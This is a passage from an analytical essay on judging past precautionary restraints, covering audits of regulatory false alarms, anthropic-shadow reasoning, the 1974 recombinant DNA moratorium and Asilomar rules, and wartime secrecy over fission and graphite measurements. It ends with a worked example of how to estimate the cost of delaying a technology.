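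Hansen and Tickner argue that these decisions were mostly reasonable when regulators made them, since nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat result would not carry over to humans. Their defence is less convincing for swine flu. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. A British team had also deliberately infected six volunteers with the virus before the vaccinations began, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

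Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. The audit cannot support so strong a conclusion, because it left 32 cases unsettled. Among the 64 cases classed as real risks, unsettled or false alarms, false alarms could make up anywhere from 6%, if all the unsettled risks prove real, to 56%, if none do. The 88 cases were also all drawn from complaints, and no one knows how many needless precautions never attracted one. Four out of 88 is therefore the share of complaints that met the auditors' standard for a false alarm, which is little evidence of how often precautions in general are mistaken.

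The standard favours the regulators because a case counted as a false alarm only if there was high confidence in safety, which is hard to prove. When the chapter appeared, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. The definition also required government action, so the biologists' voluntary pause in 1974 and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 could not count as false alarms, whatever later evidence showed.

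In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but raised a different objection, that the audit's criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as "real". The auditors, he wrote, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and doubtful statistical associations as proven causes. In one case, they treated the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. If Cox is right, some of the 28 real risks belong with the unsettled cases, and the range of possible false alarms widens further. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by the finding that genuine false alarms are few.

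A different sample gives a very different result. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 technologies and products that had caused public controversy over health between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. He counted warnings whether or not a regulator acted on them, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Mazur also deliberately chose old cases, because scientists had had a generation to settle them. An audit of recent precautions will tend to find few proven false alarms because the proof takes so long.

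### Harms that would leave no observers

If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the harm. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this effect makes survivors underestimate the worst risks. Its example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving. If 200 planets faced this risk, we would expect eruptions on 100 of them, with survivors on ten. The other 100 would have no eruption. Of the 110 planets with anyone left to study the past, only ten, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their history. The true chance was one in two, so survivors who relied only on their history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

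The factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should put no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They apply this to an argument for the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees considered whether a collider could set off a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. They thought it could not, because cosmic rays had been causing far more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years without setting one off. Ćirković and colleagues do not find this reassuring, since anyone alive to consider the question would find a past without a collapse, however common collapses were.

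Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about the planets but rejects the conclusion. The example fixes the true chance of an eruption at one in two, but real survivors don't know the chance and have to infer it. Surviving for a long time is evidence that the danger is low, and Thomas shows that this cancels the bias.

A small case illustrates why. Say that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of that history is

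11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q.

Q multiplies the result by the same amount for every value of P, so it does not affect which value fits best. This history is about 72 times more likely if P is one in 11 than if it is one in two. The observed frequency is the best estimate of P, as it would be for coin tosses.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's geology. No eruption on Earth could have prevented her from existing, so she can take the frequency of past eruptions at face value. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything relevant that she knows. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should make Jack's estimate different from hers.

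The opposing intuition comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes, which will catch no small fish however many the pond contains. Thomas replies that whether the net is evidence about the pond depends on how the fisher came to have it. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the fact that anyone is still here after billions of years is evidence about the dangers life faced in that time.

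This reply is persuasive, but it assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas holds this view, but some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world deny it, and he expects it to remain controversial.

For most restraints, this disagreement makes little difference, because a fake news campaign, a damaged crop or all but the worst pandemic would leave plenty of witnesses. Even if the feared harm is extinction, the two sides barely differ about a new technology. In the earlier example, Thomas's reasoning lowers the chance that the technology is risky from 50% to 47% after one release without harm, while someone who thinks survivors learn nothing from surviving would leave it at 50%. The gap becomes wide only after many such releases, when Thomas's reasoning would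 put the chance at 5% and the other view would still put it at 50%. The disagreement therefore matters for asteroids and volcanoes, which have a long history. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that deep history seldom provides much evidence about hazards that people create.

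## How later experiments tested the danger feared from recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop some gene-splicing experiments. The technique was about two years old, so there was almost no past experience from which to judge its dangers. Any evidence would have to come from laboratories, and over the next five years some did. Researchers eventually tried to cause one of the harms they had feared, a test that few other cases of restraint offer.

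### What the biologists were afraid of

By the early 1970s, biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular sites and left "sticky" ends. A piece from one organism could then join a piece from another if their ends matched. Biologists call the joined molecule recombinant DNA. To copy a piece of DNA, they usually joined it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, or to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They put this carrier into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign DNA as it multiplied.

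*E. coli* also lives in the human gut, which worried Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. In June 1971 he telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist whose graduate student Janet Mertz was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying this DNA might spread a cause of cancer among people. Berg asked other scientists for their views and that autumn postponed putting the DNA into bacteria, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Yi (2025) writes that the experiments of Mertz and a fellow student, John Morrow, prompted both fear and excitement among biologists.

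In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen made splicing DNA much simpler. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and some described what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked whether they had considered the risk, they hadn't thought about it at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). If those callers were typical, then without a halt, people with little training in handling germs would have done a lot of careless work.

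### The halt and the rules that replaced it

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viruses. The eleven signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that waiting would postpone or even end some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

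The decision to halt some experiments holds up well, given how little was known at the time. It covered a limited set of experiments and came with a plan for learning more. Economists place extra value on delaying an irreversible step, and that applied here because nobody could contain a bacterium once it had begun to spread from person to person. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the halt, though many disliked it.

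About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last morning they agreed by an overwhelming show of hands that the paused work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five voted against the organisers' full statement. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution and matched them to the estimated risk of each experiment.

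| Risk level | Main precautions | Example of work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | DNA from most cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses and from mammals |
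| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Genes that could make a microbe a severe danger to workers or the public |

Berg and his co-organisers relied heavily on weakened bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The halt therefore ended after seven months for most of the work, but they kept off limits the few experiments that looked riskiest, such as splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

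NIH issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P-1) to sealed laboratories (P-4). The guidelines were in some respects stricter than the Asilomar statement, which had placed tumour viruses and primate DNA at moderate risk. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described P-4 as the level for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells. Nobody had reported an accident in the meantime.

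The first major loosening of the rules took effect in January 1979 and mainly applied to work with *E. coli*, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. That September, NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt a wide range of *E. coli* experiments. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

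### A test on mice

Part of the reassurance came from the bacterium that most laboratories used, K-12, a strain of *E. coli* cultured from a Stanford patient in the 1920s. At Asilomar two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the discussion moved too fast for participants to absorb such points. Specialists dismissed the idea that splicing DNA into K-12 would make it cause an epidemic only in 1977, at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts.

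Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested the fear about cancer more directly and published their results in *Science* in 1979. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. If *E. coli* could deliver a working tumour virus to any animal, it should have been able to deliver this one to a mouse. The team spliced the virus's DNA into plasmids and into a phage called lambda, and grew them in weakened K-12. They gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection, injected others with phages or purified DNA, and checked whether the animals became infected.

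Mice did not catch polyoma virus from living bacteria that carried the viral DNA on a plasmid, or from injections of the purified plasmid DNA. They did become infected when the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it, so splicing had disabled the virus without destroying it. Polyoma DNA normally forms a ring, which the researchers had to open to splice it in, and a mouse cell cannot easily restore the ring from the spliced DNA. Some phages carried two copies of the viral DNA end to end. A cell can recover a complete ring from these, and injections of that material did infect mice.

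That December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in the journal Nature that people had read the results too favourably. Their complaint has some merit, because the phages with two copies showed that a spliced molecule could carry a live virus into an animal. But few laboratory accidents involve an injection, and anyone working with polyoma itself could infect a mouse much more easily. Splicing added a small but nonzero risk in this test.

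A harsher criticism is that scientists chose the test for political reasons. Grist, drawing on the work of the historian Susan Wright, quotes the transcript of a planning meeting where one participant said that using microbes known to cause disease made more sense scientifically but was the wrong direction politically. According to Grist, the planners wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment", some animals developed tumours even from weakened bacteria, and no major journal published the disturbing results. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the NIH team's report on its tumour tests in hamsters, which Science published in September 1979. The evidence about motive is more troubling, because people who choose an experiment for publicity have a reason to pick one they expect to go well. Grist also reports that the research was called "perfectly safe" at a 1979 NIH press conference,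 which no experiment on mice could have established.

An experiment on a modest number of animals can miss a serious risk even if none of them is infected. If 100 mice all escape infection, the true chance of infection could still be 3%, since at that rate all 100 would escape about one time in 20. A 3% risk would be alarming for thousands of people who handled such bacteria every day. Experimenters can detect smaller risks by giving each mouse far more bacteria than a person would swallow by accident, but they then have to assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose.

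The polyoma tests addressed only one of the fears of 1974. They did not examine antibiotic resistance or toxins. Part of that danger was never in doubt, because a bacterium that receives a working resistance gene becomes harder to kill. NIH kept requiring special approval for some experiments of this kind long after it had stopped requiring it for most others, so the 1974 letter was not entirely a false alarm. A short experiment also could not rule out a cancer that takes 20 years to appear. Stuart Levy found that supposedly disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted. This did not show that the strains caused harm, but the safeguards had relied on them dying.

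Later experience fills some of these gaps. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done "literally millions" of experiments in 20 years, with no documented hazard to public health. By the reasoning used for the mice, three million experiments without an accident would put the chance of one below about one in a million per experiment, provided that people would have noticed and reported it. This record is also more informative than an accident-free period under strict limits, because researchers did much of the later work with few special precautions. Scientists had also learned that DNA moves between species in nature, which made the laboratory hybrids look less novel than they had in 1974.

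### How the participants judged it

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and turned against it within months. At Asilomar he called for an end to the halt, without categorical restrictions like those one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in the previous six months. Watson's *Trying to bury Asilomar* (1978) appeared while Congress was still debating how to regulate the research. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and, according to Distillations, thought himself a "jackass" for signing.

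In an interview for Web of Stories, Watson explained the letter by saying that "we wanted to seem like good guys". He said this long after the outcome was known, so hindsight may have affected his memory of the motives. But hindsight can't explain his opposition in February 1975, when nobody knew the outcome. He complained then that no one could measure the risks, which was a fair objection to sorting experiments confidently into four levels but also a reason to start measuring.

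Watson had once been more cautious. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for progress against cancer. Watson replied that he couldn't accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research.

Berg was more guarded when a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. He said "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. He first judged the decision as he had faced it, then took account of the political trouble that followed.

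By 1995 he and Singer agreed that the scientists who had seen no risk at all had been right, but they still defended the halt. They believed that scientists' openness had helped build a public consensus for a measured approach, that the country had avoided restrictive national legislation, and that officials had been willing to adopt guidelines they could loosen as knowledge grew.

The claim about legislation depends on a doubtful guess about what would have happened without the halt. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, and the scientists' own warning had done much to bring the subject to public attention. Philip Abelson, the editor of Science, had worried that the debate would lead to harmful restrictions. The halt may deserve some credit for defeating the bills, but it had also helped provoke them. Still, Congress might have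 reacted more severely if the public had first heard of the danger from a leak or an accident.

Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, argued in his 1991 history that nobody judging Asilomar should mention the hazards that failed to appear or the benefits that did. This strict form of ex ante judgement suits the question of whether the participants behaved sensibly, but it still leaves them answerable for what they could have found out at the time. At Asilomar, Anderson asked the members of one panel which of them had experience handling germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they probably had too little.

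### Who and what the meeting left out

Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. A few participants had medical training, but the meeting was short of specialists in infectious disease. Two years later, the knowledge of such specialists did much to dispel the fear of an epidemic. If more of them had attended Asilomar, the rules for K-12 might have been milder from the start.

Other critics wanted the public to take part. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. The letter's signers, who included molecular biologists, wanted the halt to continue until the public had more say, but participants did not formally discuss it. Alexander Capron, a law professor invited by the organisers, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments" because that was a social decision.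 He was right that expertise in DNA gives nobody special authority over how much risk other people should bear. A wider meeting would still have lacked measurements of the risk, though its participants might have pressed harder for them.

The organisers deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda. Berg and Singer explain that there was too little time and that the applications were still speculative. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the meeting also explicitly excluded biological weapons. She reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later thought natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than engineered ones. His view is somewhat reassuring about the outcome, but it doesn't show that excluding weapons was wise. During the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly began trying to use the new genetics for weapons, which rules to prevent accidents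 in open laboratories could not stop.

The omissions from Asilomar's agenda drew fresh attention at the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, recalls how frightened researchers were of creating a disease by accident, but his subtitle refers to the meeting's "dark side". Distillations describes how the questions the organisers had set aside came back almost at once. In 1977 the MIT biologist Ethan Signer argued on television that the real issue was whether scientists should do this work "in the first place", which no experiment on mice could settle. A restraint can be a sensible response to the risk of accidents without addressing deliberate misuse, so evaluators should judge Asilomar's safety rules separately from its agenda.

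### What the delay cost and what the relaxations prove

The halt itself probably didn't slow research much, since it held up a limited set of experiments for seven months. The rules that followed slowed it more. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most, though he shows no calculation.

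Critics at the time thought such a delay hardly mattered. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* argued that the social benefits would be worth the same whether they arrived in 20 years or 25. That may be true of scientific knowledge for its own sake, but not of medicine, because some patients can't wait. In this case the loss was probably smaller than a two- or three-year delay suggests. Human insulin, the first medicine made by splicing, reached American patients in 1982, when most people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs or cattle. Berg and Singer also say that useful products came later than expected because the experiments were harder than anyone had thought.

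The controversy took up between a third and a half of Fredrickson's working time from 1976 to 1978, and left Berg with hardly any time for research. But laboratories gained better safety habits, which protected people from ordinary germs as well. Grace considers these habits the main benefit of the precautions that did not depend on the danger being real.

The most avoidable drawback of the restrictions was that they delayed the evidence. In his memoir Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to find out how large the risks were. The polyoma test required joining tumour virus DNA to a plasmid, which the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. It then had to wait for a suitable laboratory. In 1977 Time reported that two P-4 facilities were almost ready and that NIH was converting some abandoned germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The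 first polyoma results came out in March 1979, more than four and a half years after the letter had called for experiments to measure the hazards. If NIH had begun preparing a secure laboratory in 1974, it might have had an answer a year or two earlier without relaxing the rules for anyone else.

By then the first relaxation had already taken effect. NIH staff had run the mouse experiments, so officials may have known the results before publication, but the change also reflected the arguments about K-12 and years of work without an accident.

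The later relaxations deserve some weight in judging the decision of February 1975, because the organisers had planned for them. Their statement called for stricter standards at first, to be modified as assessments of the risks changed. A restraint that is expected to loosen does less harm if the danger turns out to be small. The provision therefore made the decision better when the organisers adopted it, and would have done so even if the danger had proved real and the controls had stayed.

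NIH deserves less credit for the guidelines of 1976. According to Walters, they contained no clear process for timely revision, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. By the start of 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. She and Berg later criticised regulators who leave strict rules in place after learning that a risk is minimal. That criticism fairly describes how ordinary work with K-12 was regulated between the Falmouth conference in 1977 and the revised guidelines of January 1979.

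## How fission secrecy depended on what rivals would have done

Scientists everywhere complied with the biologists' halt of 1974, so it stopped the experiments it was meant to stop. The physicists who kept their nuclear fission research secret had a harder task, because they feared a German atomic bomb and German chemists had already discovered fission. Secrecy could help only if it kept German scientists from learning something they would not soon have discovered themselves.

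### Measuring the time gained

When one party holds back and a rival does not, the restraint may gain only the time until the rival acts. Write T₁ for the date when the rival gets the capability with the restraint in place, and T₀ for the date when it would have done so without the restraint. The time gained is

T₁ − T₀.

If secrecy delayed an enemy's reactor from March 1943 to September, it gained six months. It gained nothing if the enemy would not have needed the withheld research. Secrecy can even speed up a rival's work, because a sudden silence may alert them.

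Historians have to estimate T₀ because it is a counterfactual date, and each rival has its own T₀ and T₁. For a withheld AI model, the date when other developers matched it gives only T₁.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Because Germany surrendered in May 1945, delaying a German bomb from 1944 to 1946 would have kept it out of the war, but delaying it from 1943 to 1944 would not have.

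### Szilard's appeal and the French reply

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons to cause more than one further split, the result is a growing chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had imagined such a reaction in 1933, before anyone knew about fission. In New York in January 1939, he heard that fission had been discovered and urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi in wanting to play down an unlikely danger and Szilard in wanting to assume it was real.

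In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that physicists might have to withhold some results and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable had come by March, when the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard's group had just found the same thing. Fermi thought scientific morality required publishing, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he asked the journal Physical Review to hold the group's papers.

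On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

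The French refused. They cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the discovery. The report was in fact about a different, harmless effect. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and they expected to lose credit and funding to anyone who broke it. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

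The French were right that silence gains little when others are about to publish, but they mistakenly thought laboratories everywhere were working on the question. Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding back its papers. A joint silence might have gained months, although German physicists could have made the measurement themselves. Instead, the French estimate led George Thomson to warn the British government, and three German scientists to write to their own authorities. Official research began in both countries.

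### The silence of 1940

After the war began in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. He also asked the US government's uranium committee to deal with secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up papers that would have established their reputations. An admiral at one of the committee's meetings replied that the scientists could censor themselves.

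In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could also split. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on 15 June, Physical Review printed a Berkeley report on the first step of this process, because its two authors had not seen the connection with fission.

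Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks these volunteers controlled everything American physicists published on fission, about 18 months before the United States entered the war.

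The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks this system mattered more than Szilard's failed appeal. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace 2014), he said the campaign had created the first serious system among physicists for reviewing papers on security grounds. Control of it passed in stages to civilian officials and then, by 1943, to the Army. According to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, his book *Restricted Data* follows official secrecy well beyond the war. The people who set up the early controls had expected them to be temporary. Anyone judging the physicists' restraint therefore has to decide how much of the later secrecy to count against it.

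### Whether silence cost Germany graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns (mb), a unit of area for how large a target each nucleus presents to a neutron.

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns, low enough for carbon to be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked him to keep it secret, and he did. Weart thought this secrecy might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and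 turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

The German conclusion came from an experiment by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across from the purest graphite that German industry made in bulk, and measured how far slow neutrons spread through it before being absorbed. This distance, L, was 36 centimetres, where the theoretical figures of Werner Heisenberg implied 61. Absorption follows from

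σₐ = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × σₛ × L²),

where N is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σₛ measures how readily they deflect neutrons. The result was 9.2 mb. To find out how much of this came from impurities, Bothe and Jensen burned some of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 mb, which left 7.5 mb for carbon itself, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8 mb. Bothe concluded that even very pure carbon would hardly do.

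That April Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found that the graphite contained boron, which the ash test had missed. Boron absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. Hanle suggested that some of it had escaped as vapour when the graphite was burned. By March 1942 he had measured about seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms, enough to explain much of the excess absorption.

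Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the usual account that Bothe's mistake ended German interest in graphite and that American silence kept anyone from correcting it. They cite a German Army review of February 1942, whose writers knew about the boron and accepted that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had thought. The reviewers still rejected graphite because they believed Germany could not practically make a purer kind.

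There was good reason to believe this. Siemens, which supplied Bothe's graphite, had made it from imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, and then had to use worse material. Coke was also so short that steel production suffered. The Göttingen physicists found that strong heating did not remove boron. Carbon made from sugar was almost free of it, but they proposed making only a few kilograms, and a reactor needed hundreds of tons. Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

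| Material | Absorption | Impurities, as boron (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 mb | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 mb | 3.4 |
| American graphite from a very pure Pennsylvania coke | 4.5 mb | 1.9 |
| The same coke with hotter furnaces, used in the first reactor | 4.1 mb | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 mb | None |

The Americans owed their success largely to the Pennsylvania coke, which they began using in the winter of 1941–42. Until then, they were unsure of graphite too. Fermi's secret value of 3.0 mb was close to the truth for pure carbon, but almost certainly too low for the commercial graphite he had tested. In January 1941 he burned a different graphite and, like Bothe, could not account for all the absorption he expected in the ash. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, equally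 pessimistic tests that month discouraged both men. The first reactor did not run until December 1942.

Keeping the figure secret denied Germany a bomb only if three things are true: publishing it would have made the Germans distrust Bothe's result, they could then have obtained enough pure graphite, and their reactor would have led to a bomb before May 1945. Hanle's work undermines the first condition, because the Germans came to distrust the result without American help. The difficulty of obtaining enough pure graphite weakens the argument more. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's view that German officials and scientists also believed no one could finish a nuclear weapon in time for the war.

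This evidence is strongest for the decision of 1942. In 1940, before Bothe's test, the Army had more patience with the project, so publication then might have led it to look harder for clean coke. In 1947 a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that his factory could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time. Park and colleagues suspect the manager meant a heat treatment that removes other impurities but leaves the boron. Even if he was right, a laboratory sample would not have been enough for a reactor. Secrecy about graphite probably delayed Germany little, if at all.

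Pegram's request was still sensible. If he had put the chances of those three steps at 50%, 20% and 10%, publication would have had a 1% chance of giving Hitler a bomb. Staying silent meant that Fermi lost some credit for a time, and it may also have hurt an ally, since the British went on treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

### The clue in the missing papers

In the Soviet Union, by contrast, secrecy may have sped up work on a bomb. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron, wanted his country to resume the nuclear research it had dropped after the German invasion. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet one.

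The letter's effect is doubtful. Reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for the New York Review of Books in 1995, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence also had far better evidence than the absence of fission papers from journals. By October 1941, a spy had sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

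Even that report had no immediate effect. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick, Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work arrived by another route. The project stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, when Stalin made it an emergency programme. The first Soviet reactor ran in December 1946, and the first bomb exploded in August 1949.

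If Flerov's letter brought the 1942 order forward by a few months, it probably brought the bomb forward by less. In August 1945 the Soviet government still did not know where it would get enough uranium, and an earlier order would not have solved that. But his inference shows a weakness in this kind of secrecy, which is that an attentive reader could notice that the results Breit's committee kept out of the journals were missing.

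Open publication had helped Soviet physicists too. Peierls had published a method for calculating how much material a bomb would need, after wondering whether he should. Holloway says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton relied on that paper to calculate a figure of 10 kilograms, in a study still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941. Withholding Peierls's paper might have slowed them, though they were good enough physicists to have found another way.

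### What the archives could settle

Nobody in Washington could have made these comparisons in 1945. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Former Manhattan Project scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They had good reason to think that physicists in other countries could find the same laws of nature, but they could not check how far the Soviet programme had got.

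American investigators recovered 394 German research reports at the end of the war. Soviet sources became available only from the late 1980s, and Russia declassified many more after Holloway had finished his book. These documents can correct the memories of people with a reputation to protect. In 1967 Heisenberg blamed the graphite result on air between Bothe's blocks. Park and colleagues simulated the experiment and found that an air content of 1% would have raised the absorption to 17.7 mb, almost twice what Bothe reported.

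The archives are much better evidence of what happened under secrecy than of what would have happened without it. They record what German physicists measured and why the German Army rejected graphite, but not what either would have done if Fermi had published his graphite results. Historians can therefore agree on what the documents show and still disagree about whether his silence mattered.

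## Counting what a delay cost

Fermi's silence about graphite deprived him of some credit for a time and probably did little other damage. Many restraints do more harm to outsiders, such as people who would have eaten a crop, taken a medicine or used cheaper electricity. Economists have tried to measure these losses, but their estimates depend heavily on when they assume the technology would otherwise have been released.

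### How the estimates work

An estimator has to decide when the technology would have come out without the restraint, how quickly people would have taken it up, how much each user would have gained, and how much ordinary harm it would have done them. The cost of delay is then the sum, over all years, of

(U₀ − U₁) × (b − h).

Here U₀ is the number of users in a given year without the restraint, U₁ is the number with it, b is the yearly benefit per user and h is the yearly harm. If h includes the danger that the restraint was meant to prevent, adding that danger separately as harm avoided would count it twice.

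Suppose a government approves a new water filter in 2020, after holding it back over doubts about its coating. One million people use it in the first year, two million in the second, and so on until use levels off at five million. Each user gains $20 a year in better health and suffers side effects worth $2. The cost of the delay depends on when the filter would otherwise have gone on sale:

| Assumed release without the restraint | Lost before 2020 | Lost later, while use catches up | Total |
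|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $720 million | $180 million | $900 million |
| 2016 | $180 million | $180 million | $360 million |
| 2019 | $18 million | $72 million | $90 million |
| 2020 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Each extra year of delay adds $90 million to the estimated cost. One economist might count the delay from the date the inventors first promised, and another from the date when a factory could have supplied the filters. If those dates were 2010 and 2016, their estimates would differ by $540 million even if they agreed about everything else.

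The benefit per user also depends on what people did during the delay. If most of them boiled their water, the filter would have added less than $20 per user.

### Golden Rice in India

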